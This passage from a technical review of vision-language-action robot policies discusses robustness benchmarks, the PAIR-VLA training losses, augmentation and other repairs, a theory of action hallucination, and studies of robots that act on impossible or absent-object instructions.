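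LIBERO-MOR applies 22 perturbations to seven models, and Chen and colleagues describe none of the models as RL-trained. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate averaged 48.6 percent across the perturbations, compared with 92.5 percent in normal conditions. Some of that drop may come from an unintended difference between the normal and perturbed runs, because even very mild changes had large effects. Compressing the image to a JPEG of 90 percent quality, a barely visible change, cut success to 70 percent, and other very mild changes reduced it by about as much. In LIBERO-RIG, the mildest level lowered the models' success by only two points on average. LIBERO-MOR's comparisons between perturbations are therefore more reliable than its total drop.

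The two benchmarks also give different results for errors in the gripper position that the robot reports to the policy. Chen and colleagues found these errors among the most harmful perturbations, while Cui and colleagues found no effect, even when they corrupted OpenVLA-OFT's position data completely. But when they put the same errors into the controller that moves the arm, 2-centimetre errors reduced success from 96 to 47 percent. If the errors in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller, that would explain the difference.

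## PAIR-VLA: teaching a policy which visual changes to ignore

RL in unchanged scenes left RIPT-VLA about as fragile as its starting checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PPO and SFT policies lost the same share of their success when only the look of the scene changed. PAIR-VLA, introduced in *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tries to fix this weakness during RL by adding two terms to PPO. One trains the policy to act the same way when a visual change doesn't affect the task, such as a different table surface. The other trains it to act differently when the object it must grasp has moved. In simulation, PAIR-VLA raised average success in unfamiliar visual conditions by 9 points for OpenVLA and 17 points for $\pi_{0.5}$, compared with PPO alone.

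### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the arm puts the carrot on the plate while a sponge lies nearby. PPO makes the policy more likely to repeat those actions when it receives the same images. The reward is the same whether the policy found the carrot by its shape or by its distance from the sponge, and the update contains no information about what to do if the sponge is gone.

In *ROAD-VLA*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address a related limit of PPO, which gives each sampled action a single advantage value even though OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per action. They convert that value into a target distribution for every token and report better results than PPO in nearly all their settings. This richer signal still concerns one image at a time and does not compare two versions of a scene.

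The usual remedy is to train on more varied images. In domain randomisation, the simulator changes its own settings between episodes. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varies the background, distracting objects, camera, lighting and table. If $\xi$ stands for these settings, training looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big]$$

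Researchers later randomised physical properties such as mass and friction as well. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a version that widened the ranges as the policy improved, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to handle a real Rubik's Cube. Image augmentation takes less work because it alters existing pictures, for instance by cropping them or shifting their colours, rather than rendering new ones.

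Augmentation can help a great deal. *REKI* (2026) reports that its VLA scored more than 20 points lower under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus when trained without image augmentation or without randomly dropping cameras. In RL, developers must also choose whether to give the altered images to the policy, the value function or both. According to *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026), nobody had previously studied this choice for VLAs.

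But the average above treats each scene separately, so a policy can score well by learning what to do under each appearance it meets, without learning that appearance is irrelevant. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on varied images works on its own. They trained two VLAs with the same architecture on the same augmented data. The one trained by plain imitation succeeded 82.0 percent of the time in normal LIBERO scenes but only 38.2 percent under visual changes. The other used their method, DILL, which also trains the model to separate the task from its appearance. It succeeded 81.6 percent of the time in normal scenes and 69.1 percent under visual changes.

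Augmentation can also teach a policy to ignore too much. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on demonstrations with random changes in hue, saturation and brightness. In simulation, the model then coped with a coloured spotlight that had cut success to zero without augmentation. On one suite, it succeeded in 90.5 percent of attempts with greyscale images and 89.8 percent with colour ones, so it had apparently learned to ignore colour altogether. On a real arm told to pick up either a red or a blue ball, success fell from 78.8 percent without augmentation to 48.8 percent with it, roughly what choosing a ball at random would give. Varying only saturation and brightness raised success to 95.0 percent.

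The same fix barely helped $\pi_{0.5}$, which went from 47.5 to 51.3 percent. This model often grasped the wrong ball even without augmentation, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its trouble with colour comes from pretraining. They did not test the pretrained model itself. If they are right, the weakness carried over into the policy, and varied lighting in later training could not remove it.

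### How PAIR-VLA builds its paired images

PAIR-VLA starts from the image $o_t$ that the robot receives at step $t$ and makes two altered versions of it.

The task-preserving image changes the surroundings. Before training, the simulator renders a set of scenes with various table surfaces and every object invisible. During training, a mask $m_t$ has the value 1 for pixels that show the robot, the target object or the plate, and 0 for all others. The method picks one of the empty scenes, $b$, and pastes the masked pixels onto it. At each pixel $p$, the new image is

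$$\tilde o_t^{\text{prev}}(p)=\begin{cases}o_t(p) & \text{if } m_t(p)=1\\ b(p) & \text{if } m_t(p)=0\end{cases}$$

In the result, the table looks different and the sponge is gone, but the arm, carrot and plate are exactly where they were, so the correct movement is the same.

To make the task-altering image, the simulator moves the target object by a random distance, turns it by a random angle and renders the scene again. A grasp that worked on the carrot before the move might now miss it.

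The robot always acts on the original image. Training uses the two altered images only to update the policy, and they need no demonstrations or rewards of their own.

### The two losses

The invariance loss is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the original image and for the task-preserving one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t,\ell)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde o_t^{\text{prev}},\ell)]\big)\Big]$$

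Here $\ell$ is the instruction, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means the update treats the second distribution as a fixed target. Training therefore moves the policy's behaviour in the cluttered scene towards its behaviour in the cleared one. That is probably the right direction, since the starting checkpoints were trained on demonstrations with no distracting objects.

A policy that made the same movement whatever it saw would have an invariance loss of zero. The sensitivity loss works against this by rewarding a difference between the original and the task-altering image, up to a limit $c$:

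$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\Big(c,\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t,\ell)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde o_t^{\text{alt}},\ell)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Without the limit, training could keep lowering this loss by pushing the two distributions further apart, which would destabilise PPO. The loss only trains the policy to move differently when the position changes, so the policy still has to learn from reward which movement suits the new position.

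Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the negative of PPO's clipped objective. The usual KL penalty compares two policies on the same image, whereas both new terms compare one policy on two images.

A hypothetical policy with three possible actions shows how the terms work. The carrot is to the left of the gripper, and a sponge is to the right.

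| Image | Left | Forward | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Task-preserving: sponge gone, new table | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Task-altering: carrot moved to the right | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The invariance loss is

$$0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.8}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.15}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.05}\approx 0.105$$

and the divergence for the sensitivity loss is

$$0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.040$$

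With Peng and colleagues' OpenVLA settings ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$, $c=0.8$), the two terms add $0.105-0.2\times0.040\approx0.097$ to the PPO loss. The sponge and the table affect this policy more than the carrot's position does, but the carrot's position should matter more. Since the update treats the lower two rows as fixed, both terms raise the probability of moving left in the original image.

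If the policy later gave the moved carrot probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, with the other rows unchanged, the second divergence would be about 0.90. That exceeds the limit, so the sensitivity loss would stay at −0.8 and stop pushing the distributions apart.

Applying this to $\pi_{0.5}$ takes an extra step because the model produces an action by gradually refining random noise, which does not directly provide the action probabilities that PPO needs. Peng and colleagues used an existing method that adds a little noise at each refinement, so that each refinement has a known probability. They set $\alpha=4$, $\beta=4$ and $c=0.08$ for this model, whose divergences are on a different scale.

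### Results in simulation

The experiments used ManiSkill3 and a task much like that of Liu and colleagues, in which the arm puts a named object on a plate. Both models began RL from checkpoints trained on about 16,000 demonstrations. During RL, each scene contained one distracting object and one of 16 table surfaces, and the lighting never changed. The tests used new tables, 20 new lighting conditions, target positions outside the training area, or two to eight distracting objects, half of them from a set not used in training. Each figure below is the average of three training runs, with 128 test episodes per run and condition.

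| Policy | New table | New lighting | New target position | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 86.98% | 72.14% | 83.59% | 68.88% | 77.90% |
| OpenVLA, PAIR-VLA | 94.53% | 80.47% | 90.63% | 82.36% | 87.00% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, PPO | 63.54% | 28.54% | 56.46% | 36.46% | 46.25% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, invariance loss only | 72.92% | 44.58% | 67.92% | 50.00% | 58.86% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, sensitivity loss only | 63.96% | 33.54% | 53.33% | 41.10% | 47.98% |
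| $\pi_{0.5}$, PAIR-VLA | 80.21% | 51.67% | 69.38% | 50.21% | 62.87% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the invariance loss alone raised the average by 12.61 points, the sensitivity loss alone by 1.73, and the two together by 16.62. With the invariance loss alone, success under new lighting rose by 16 points, even though the paired images never differed in lighting. This result suggests that comparing images during RL can make a policy robust to somewhat more visual variation than its training included. Liu and colleagues had doubted that ordinary SFT and RL could do this.

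The sensitivity loss is harder to assess. Peng and colleagues say it gives a consistent gain on its own, but success with new target positions fell by 3 points, even though this loss varies the target's position. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is about 3.5 points, so both this fall and the small average gain may be noise. Adding the sensitivity loss to the invariance loss raised success by about 7 points for new tables and new lighting, but by almost nothing for new target positions or clutter. It therefore seems to help the policy focus on the target in general more than it helps with unfamiliar positions.

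Every policy succeeded less often in more cluttered scenes. With eight distracting objects, OpenVLA succeeded in 72 percent of attempts when trained with PAIR-VLA and 56 percent when trained with PPO. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 33 percent with PAIR-VLA and 21 percent with PPO.

These tests compare two RL-trained policies in changed conditions, so a higher score could partly reflect a better policy overall. A separate camera-angle test with $\pi_{0.5}$ avoids this problem. Its task-preserving image showed the same scene from another camera position. Training covered rotations from 0 to 20 degrees, and the two policies did equally well within that range.

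| Camera rotation | PPO | PAIR-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20° (training range) | 70.97% | 70.36% |
| 24° | 27.92% | 38.34% |
| 28° | 20.63% | 32.92% |

When the camera was rotated to 24 degrees, 4 degrees beyond the training range, PPO's success rate fell by 43 points from its level within that range, and PAIR-VLA's fell by 32. The added loss terms therefore made the policy less fragile, but it still lost nearly half its success rate.

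PAIR-VLA also learned faster than PPO. In a scene with one familiar distracting object, OpenVLA reached 90 percent success within 80 training steps with PAIR-VLA, compared with about 240 with PPO. Computation fell by less than the number of steps did, because each PAIR-VLA update processes three versions of every image. Training took about a day on eight H100 GPUs for OpenVLA and three days for $\pi_{0.5}$. Once trained, the policy needs no extra computation.

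$\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded only 51.67 percent of the time under new lighting. The same model scored 96.1 percent under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, so this weakness depends heavily on how engineers fine-tune and test the model. The score may be lower here because the ManiSkill3 task gives the policy a single outside camera, and a wrist camera accounted for much of the robustness to lighting in other VLAs.

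All of these results come from one simulated task, and the method relies on the simulator to supply exact object masks and to render the scene again with the carrot moved. Peng and colleagues suggest that a segmentation model such as SAM 3, which finds the outlines of objects in ordinary photographs, could supply the masks for real images, but they have not tested how much errors in those masks would matter. A person also has to decide in advance which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on the task. The table's colour does not matter for picking up a carrot, but it would if the instruction were to put the carrot on the green table.

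### Other repairs and what they cost

Engineers can also limit how strongly a policy reacts to small changes, as RobustVLA does, or train it on demonstrations to separate the task from its appearance, as DILL does. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA, which cleans up the camera image before the policy receives it.

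| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Tested on an RL-trained policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR-VLA | Adds two losses to PPO | Two extra images per observation in training | Yes |
| RobustVLA | Penalises sensitivity and abrupt updates during RL | About 24 hours of training on one GPU | Yes |
| DILL | Adds encoders and losses to training on demonstrations | 273 GPU-hours once, then 42% more fine-tuning cost | No |
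| BYOVLA | Edits the image and leaves the policy alone | Up to about 5 seconds at the start of an episode | No |

Another option is to preserve the pretrained features, but the simplest way to do this, freezing the whole VLM, has worked poorly in RL. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) combined domain randomisation with a simple success reward, and found that policies with a frozen VLM reached a lower peak and often declined towards zero success in long training runs.

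**RobustVLA.** Zhang and colleagues add two penalties to PPO:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Jac}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\|\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|^2,\ G_{\max}\big)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{smooth}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\|^2\big]$$

The first penalty measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to a small change in the observation $s$, up to a cap $G_{\max}$. The second measures how far the policy's average action $\mu$ has moved since the previous round, when the policy's weights were $\theta^-$. Unlike PAIR-VLA, the first penalty does not distinguish a change in the table from a change in the carrot's position. Calculating it for every pixel would take too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues apply it to the language model's internal encoding. As a result, it does not directly limit how the image encoders react.

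RobustVLA tests its method on LIBERO with five kinds of image change, with random errors in the robot's actions, and with a rotated image and action errors together. One version of the method also adjusts the amount of noise in training according to the policy's current success rate.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA, adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image changes | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
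| Action errors | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotation and action errors | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The first two columns again compare a policy before and after ordinary RL. RL made no difference under image changes and lowered success by 3 points under action errors. It helped under the combined disturbance, but almost all of the gain came from the Long suite, where success rose from 40.8 to 72.2 percent.

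RobustVLA improved on RIPT-VLA by only 1.7 points under image changes and 4.3 under action errors. The penalties may not account for all of this improvement, because training started from RIPT-VLA's adapters and used ten additional rewards for partial progress. But removing either penalty lowered performance in one of the combined tests.

In DILL, Kim and colleagues first train two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give the same output for a clip and for a visually altered copy of it. The domain encoder learns to give the same output for different clips with the same alteration, such as the same camera angle or blur. A further loss discourages the two outputs from sharing information. The VLA then learns from demonstrations to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, while keeping its summary of the current image separate from the domain encoder's output. It chooses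 actions based on the prediction and the summary.

To test for shortcuts, Kim and colleagues trained on two groups of tasks, showing one group only from the left and the other only from the right, and then swapped the camera positions. An ordinary VLA never completed the task it was given. In 73 percent of attempts it took the shortcut, doing a task it had seen from that camera position in training. With augmented data, it succeeded in 2 percent of attempts and took the shortcut in 69 percent. DILL succeeded in 58 percent and took the shortcut in 5 percent. A version that predicted the future output of an ordinary video encoder still never succeeded, so predicting future frames was not enough by itself.

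The method also worked on a real robot arm. When the team swapped the pairing of target colour and camera position, DILL followed 80.2 percent of instructions, while the ordinary VLA followed 29.7 percent. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter that the encoders had never trained on, DILL succeeded in 82.0 percent of attempts and the ordinary VLA in 64.0 percent.

DILL's robustness is limited to visual changes. With the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, its success rate fell from 81.6 to 2.9 percent, while OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 70.5 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to poor language grounding. They report no score on reworded instructions for the ordinary VLA, so it is unclear whether DILL's training caused the problem. It is also unknown whether RL would preserve the separation between task and appearance, since rewards in scenes with a fixed camera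 would not reinforce it.

At the start of an episode, BYOVLA uses the VLM GPT-4o to list the objects and background areas irrelevant to the instruction, and a segmentation model to locate them in the image. It then blurs each object, or adds noise to each background area, and measures how much the VLA's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background area, an image editor removes the object or recolours the area.

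Hancock and colleagues tested this on a real arm with two VLAs trained on demonstrations, Octo and OpenVLA. Distracting objects lowered Octo's success rate by 40 points from 67 percent, and BYOVLA fully restored it. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 100 to about 60 percent, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points. Most conditions had only 15 attempts, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

Removing every irrelevant object, whether or not the policy reacted to it, did not restore Octo's performance. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training scenes contained clutter, so heavily edited images were unfamiliar. In the OpenVLA tests, GPT-4o often missed pot lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining drop in performance.

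The GPT-4o query takes up to three seconds and the other steps take about two, whereas OpenVLA normally chooses six actions per second. The system therefore runs its check once per episode and bases its edits on the result, which suits a still kitchen but not one where people move about. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) similarly removes distracting objects from the first frame and reuses the cleaned background for the rest of the episode.

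PAIR-VLA's task-preserving image is much like one of these edited images, except that the policy needs it only in training. Run-time editing works without access to the policy's weights, so an engineer could add it to a policy that has already been trained with RL. It might help such a policy more or less than it helps Octo and OpenVLA, depending on how much clutter the RL training included.

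## Invalid robot actions and where they come from

The weaknesses described so far appear when conditions change, but a robot policy can also produce action hallucinations, such as a path through the table, in conditions just like those it trained on. These need not come from the pretrained VLM. Soh and Lim (2026) prove in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* that a common VLA design can produce them even with perfect perception. Two other errors, acting on commands about absent objects and losing track of the target, could come from the pretrained model, but the evidence is less direct, and much of it points to training on robot demonstrations. None of these studies compares a policy before and after RL, so any claim about how RL would affect such errors is an inference.

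### Action hallucination and plan hallucination

Let $s$ be the true physical state of the robot and its surroundings. Soh and Lim define a function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$ that equals 1 if carrying out action $a$ from state $s$ respects all physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. If $a$ is a whole sequence of movements, every moment of it has to pass. The part of the VLA that generates movements, called the action head, receives a context $c$ from the VLM and a sample of random noise $Z$. An action hallucination is an action with $f_{\text{phys}}=0$, and its probability is

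$$H=\Pr_Z\big[f_{\text{phys}}(s,\pi_\theta(c,Z))=0\big]$$

A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint at some step or fails to reach the goal. An arm that moves safely above the table until time runs out has produced a plan hallucination but no action hallucination. This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of "hallucination" because it covers every failed attempt at a solvable task.

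For their main results, Soh and Lim assume that the context given to the action head contains everything about the state that matters for the task. They chose this assumption to favour the policy and to separate errors in generating actions from errors in perception. It rules out the pretrained VLM as the cause of the invalid actions, because under this assumption the VLM never misses an obstacle or gets a carrot's location wrong. On a real robot, the VLM may well cause further invalid actions, but even a perfect VLM would not remove the ones that the theory describes.

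### Two safe routes and the collisions between them

The theory covers VLAs such as $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, whose action heads turn random noise into a movement through a series of small refinements. In a given scene, a small change in the noise produces only a small change in the movement. OpenVLA chooses among discrete tokens, so this argument does not apply to it.

Soh and Lim use the example of a robot that has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can pass on the left or the right, but any path through the middle hits the island. Suppose one noise value produces the left route and another produces the right one. Gaussian noise has no gaps, so every value between the two can also occur. As the noise changes gradually from the first value to the second, the route shifts gradually from left to right, and at some point it must hit the island. Nearby noise values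 also cause collisions, so the probability of a collision is above zero. A policy of this kind that uses both routes must therefore sometimes produce an invalid action, however much data it trained on.

To put a number on this, suppose there are $M$ separate groups of safe actions, called modes. Any two modes are at least $2W$ apart, and a forbidden zone of width $W$ surrounds each. Let $L$ be the most by which the action head can magnify a small change in the noise, so a smoother head has a smaller $L$. Then

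$$H\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+W/L\big)-p_i\Big]-q(R)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit $L$ has to hold only for noise within distance $R$ of zero. The probability that the noise falls within that distance and produces mode $i$ is $p_i$, and the probability that it falls outside is $q(R)$.

If each of two modes has probability 0.46, $W/L=0.1$ and the tail term $q(R)$ is negligible, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.46)\approx-0.1$ and

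$$H\ge 2\,\big[\Phi(-0.1+0.1)-0.46\big]=2\,(0.50-0.46)=0.08$$

At least 8 percent of the actions are invalid, which is easy to see with one-dimensional noise. Crossing a gap of $2W$ requires the noise to change by at least $2W/L=0.2$. Noise below −0.1 sends the robot left and noise above 0.1 sends it right, each 46 percent of the time. The other 8 percent of the time, the noise falls between these values and sends the robot into the island.

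A steeper head or a preference for one route would lower this figure. A head ten times as steep, with $W/L=0.01$, could use both routes equally with only 0.8 percent of its actions invalid, but developers usually encourage smoothness because it makes training more stable. If 90 percent of actions go left and 7 percent go right, the bound at $W/L=0.1$ falls to about 3 percent. It reaches zero if the policy abandons the right-hand route, but the policy may then have no alternative when something blocks the left.

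Soh and Lim do not estimate $W$ or $L$ for any real VLA, so their bound does not predict how often a particular robot will fail. The bound also matters less for very small movements, since an arm can usually move a few millimetres in most directions without hitting anything. The problem returns when a VLA commits to a long chunk of movements at once, or when a step between two good steps is safe but leads to a dead end.

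### Precise contacts and long tasks

Some tasks have only one connected set of valid actions, but that set is very thin. Soh and Lim describe grasping a mug from the side with $d=7$ numbers for the gripper's position and orientation. Valid grasps vary in only $k=2$ ways, the angle around the mug and the height. If the task tolerates an error of $\delta$, the valid actions fill a thin region whose volume is proportional to $\delta^{d-k}$, or $\delta^5$. For small $\delta$, this gives

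$$H\ge 1-C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max}$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the valid set and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density the policy reaches within it. Halving the tolerance makes the region 32 times smaller, so keeping this bound at the same level takes a density 32 times as high.

The action head can reach such a density by squeezing a large range of noise into a small range of actions, which Soh and Lim call collapse. It can also map many separate ranges of noise to the same actions, which they call folding. If it does neither, it produces invalid actions. Flow matching, the method behind many recent action heads, is invertible in theory, so it cannot fold.

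Generating an action in many small refinements makes the squeezing easier, because each step has to contribute only a little. If no step shrinks any distance to less than 90 percent of its previous length, each halving of the tolerance in the mug example adds about five steps to the minimum number required:

$$\frac{(d-k)\ln 2}{d\,\ln(1/0.9)}=\frac{5\times0.693}{7\times0.105}\approx4.7$$

Long tasks are a third barrier because at every step the policy has to choose a valid action that leaves the robot able to reach the goal in time. If the probability of doing so is at most $\gamma$ at each step, the chance of completing $T$ steps is at most $\gamma^T$, by the same arithmetic as for the fatal errors described earlier. Longer action chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder, because every movement in the chunk has to be right.

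A robot could also generate many complete plans and use a checker to reject the bad ones. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=50$, at most 0.5 percent of proposed plans are valid, and the robot needs about 580 proposals for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the checker accepts every valid plan and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 invalid ones, about one in six accepted plans would still be invalid, because invalid plans are so much more common.

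Soh and Lim conclude that a planner should use each check to improve its next proposals. If the share of valid plans doubled every round, ten rounds would be enough to meet their condition for the same 95 percent. One way to do this is tree search, which can check only the first movement and, if it causes a collision, discard every plan that starts with it.

### Soh and Lim's experiments and remedies

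The experiments use small networks on artificial problems, without a real VLA or robot. In one problem, an action is a point on a plane, and safe actions lie in horizontal strips separated by forbidden gaps. Soh and Lim trained flow-matching and diffusion networks on safe actions only, then drew a million samples for each setting. The share of invalid actions rose with $W/L$ and roughly in proportion to the number of strips the networks covered. In a simplified version of the mug task, the share rose sharply as the tolerance tightened. When the networks used more refinement steps, each step squeezed the noise less, as the theory predicts.

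To avoid the collisions between modes, Soh and Lim propose that the policy first make a discrete choice, such as left or right, and then generate a movement for that choice alone. They cite two systems, VFP and Hybrid Diffusion Planner, that performed better because they combined discrete choices with continuous movements. In a VLA, the VLM could make the choice, but they note that the planner would then be responsible for avoiding invalid behaviour. If the VLM misjudged which side of the island was free, this inherited error could cause the robot to collide with something.

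For precise contacts, an engineer can use more refinement steps, and can also use a conventional controller or touch sensors to correct the proposed action to the nearest valid one. For long tasks, Soh and Lim recommend checking the result and replanning after each subtask, which replaces one long sequence with several short ones.

### Commands about objects that are not there

A person might ask a robot for the red mug when there is no mug in the room. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) classifies the situations in which a robot should decline to act, and calls this one a missing referent. Soh and Lim's theory does not cover this case because they consider only tasks that have a solution.

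VLMs can describe objects that are not in an image, so a VLA that acts on a command involving an absent object may have inherited this tendency. But a policy would also act if it ignored the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT does in some scenes, or had never learned to keep still. A VLM agent that writes out its plan may describe the absent object as present, but most VLAs output only movements, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

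*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on LIBERO tasks with instructions that could not be carried out. One group of tests replaced an object named in the instruction with one that was absent from the scene or that the robot could not identify there. The table shows how often each VLA completed the original task anyway.

| Model | Valid instruction | Object absent or unidentifiable |
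|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.5% | 76.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2% | 76.4% |
| UniVLA | 79.8% | 60.2% |

The average in the last column is 64.3 percent. OpenVLA's low figure does not mean that it recognised the instructions as impossible. Hou and colleagues examined cases, across all the kinds of impossible instruction, in which a model failed after succeeding with the matching valid instruction. In these cases, OpenVLA still moved on average 69 percent as far towards the original target as it had with the valid instruction, and its movements were only 37 percent smaller.

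Adding a prompt that told the models to check whether the task was possible did not reliably help. With this prompt, OpenVLA completed the original task 5 points less often after an impossible instruction, but its success with valid instructions also fell by 20 points.

These results could simply mean that the policies ignore the instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, avoided this problem by using LIBERO's Goal suite, where one scene supports ten tasks. They gave six VLA checkpoints an empty instruction, and every robot started moving in all 200 episodes. Five checkpoints completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of episodes.

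With the two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints, the instruction did determine which task the robot carried out, but not whether it started one. When the instruction described an impossible action with objects that were present, the robot still completed some task in 61 to 73 percent of episodes.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which all begin with an instruction and end with the task completed. None shows a robot staying still because it can't carry out the instruction. Some developers also remove recorded steps in which the robot does not move, and Liu and colleagues did much the same for their SFT policy. If this explanation is right, SFT introduced the weakness, and the pretrained VLM need not have hallucinated anything. Kachaev and colleagues' comparison of OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM also points to robot training as a source of error. A more direct test would be to ask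 the original VLM about the same absent objects and compare its answers with the VLA's movements.

### Teaching a robot to reject impossible instructions

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem by adding false instructions to the training data. Their model, IVA, generates text as well as movements and builds on LLARVA, a VLA with a frozen CLIP image encoder. They trained IVA by SFT on 800 episodes for each of nine tasks in the RLBench simulator, with LoRA adapters on the part of the model that produces the output.

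About 20 percent of the episodes contained an absurd request, such as "open the top elephant", which the model learned to refuse. About 65 percent contained a plausible mistake, such as asking the robot to close a safe when the scene had only a jar, and the model learned to ask whether the person meant the jar. The mistaken instruction appeared in a tenth of the steps in those episodes.

In 25 test episodes per task, IVA detected all the plausible mistakes and LLARVA detected none. Hsieh and colleagues give a detection rate of 97.78 percent for absurd requests, but that figure is the average over both kinds of request. The scores for absurd requests alone average 95.6 percent across the nine tasks. The reported overall gain in detection also differs between the preprint (97.56 percent) and the abstract published with the conference version (58.89 percent), so the scores for individual tasks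 are a safer guide.

LLARVA's score of zero is a weak baseline, since its training included no false instructions. IVA succeeded in 42.67 percent of episodes with valid instructions and LLARVA in 38.67 percent, a difference well within the margin of error, so learning to refuse did not noticeably harm normal performance. Detecting false instructions and carrying out valid ones are also quite separate abilities, because IVA detected every false instruction in the jar task but never closed the jar.

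IVA's image encoder stayed frozen, so the pretrained visual features evidently contained enough information to distinguish a jar from a safe in these scenes. Rejecting an instruction that mentions an elephant is weaker evidence about those features, because the model could have learned that the word never appears in a valid instruction. The tests used the same kinds of instructions as training and were all run in simulation.

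Teaching a model to reject one kind of bad instruction does not necessarily teach it to reject another. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T to keep still when given empty, neutral or random text, which replaced 15 percent of the training instructions. The model then never completed a task when the instruction did not specify one, although the arm stayed reliably in place in only one of three training runs. It still started moving when the instruction described an impossible task.

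*Leap-VLA* used more specific examples, pairing scenes from the Goal suite with instructions from other suites that mentioned at least one absent object. It labelled these pairs with the action "do nothing". These 240 episodes made up 23 percent of the fine-tuning exposure and partly fixed the weakness without new recordings. The paper attributes the weakness to a shortcut from instruction to action that skips checking the image.

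### Weak visual grounding

A robot can also respond too little to an object that is present. VLMs sometimes answer from what usually goes together in language instead of from the image, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, looked for a similar problem inside VLAs. They covered the target object with the image's average colour and measured how much this changed each layer's output:

$$\text{object awareness}_k=\frac{\|h^k_{\text{masked}}-h^k_{\text{original}}\|}{\|h^k_{\text{original}}\|}$$

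Here $h^k$ is the output of layer $k$ used to produce the action. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the score rose up to the middle layers and fell in the late ones, just before the model chose its movement. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as visual evidence fading. The score could also fall because late layers add other information about the movement, which would shrink the object's share of the total without removing the information about the object.

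Their method, also called STAR, changes the last third of the layers while the robot is running and leaves the weights alone. Each layer normally adds an update $\Delta h^k$ to the output of the layer before it. STAR replaces this with a running average of the updates:

$$m^k=\beta\,m^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k$$

This carries information about the object from earlier layers into later ones. The value of $\beta$ varies between 0.25 and 0.55. It is higher when the arm moves steadily in one direction and lower when it turns or changes speed, so that the method interferes less with delicate movements.

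Zhao and colleagues tested STAR on SimplerEnv and on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed objects, positions, goals, wording and surroundings.

| Model and benchmark | Without STAR | With STAR |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 36.0% |
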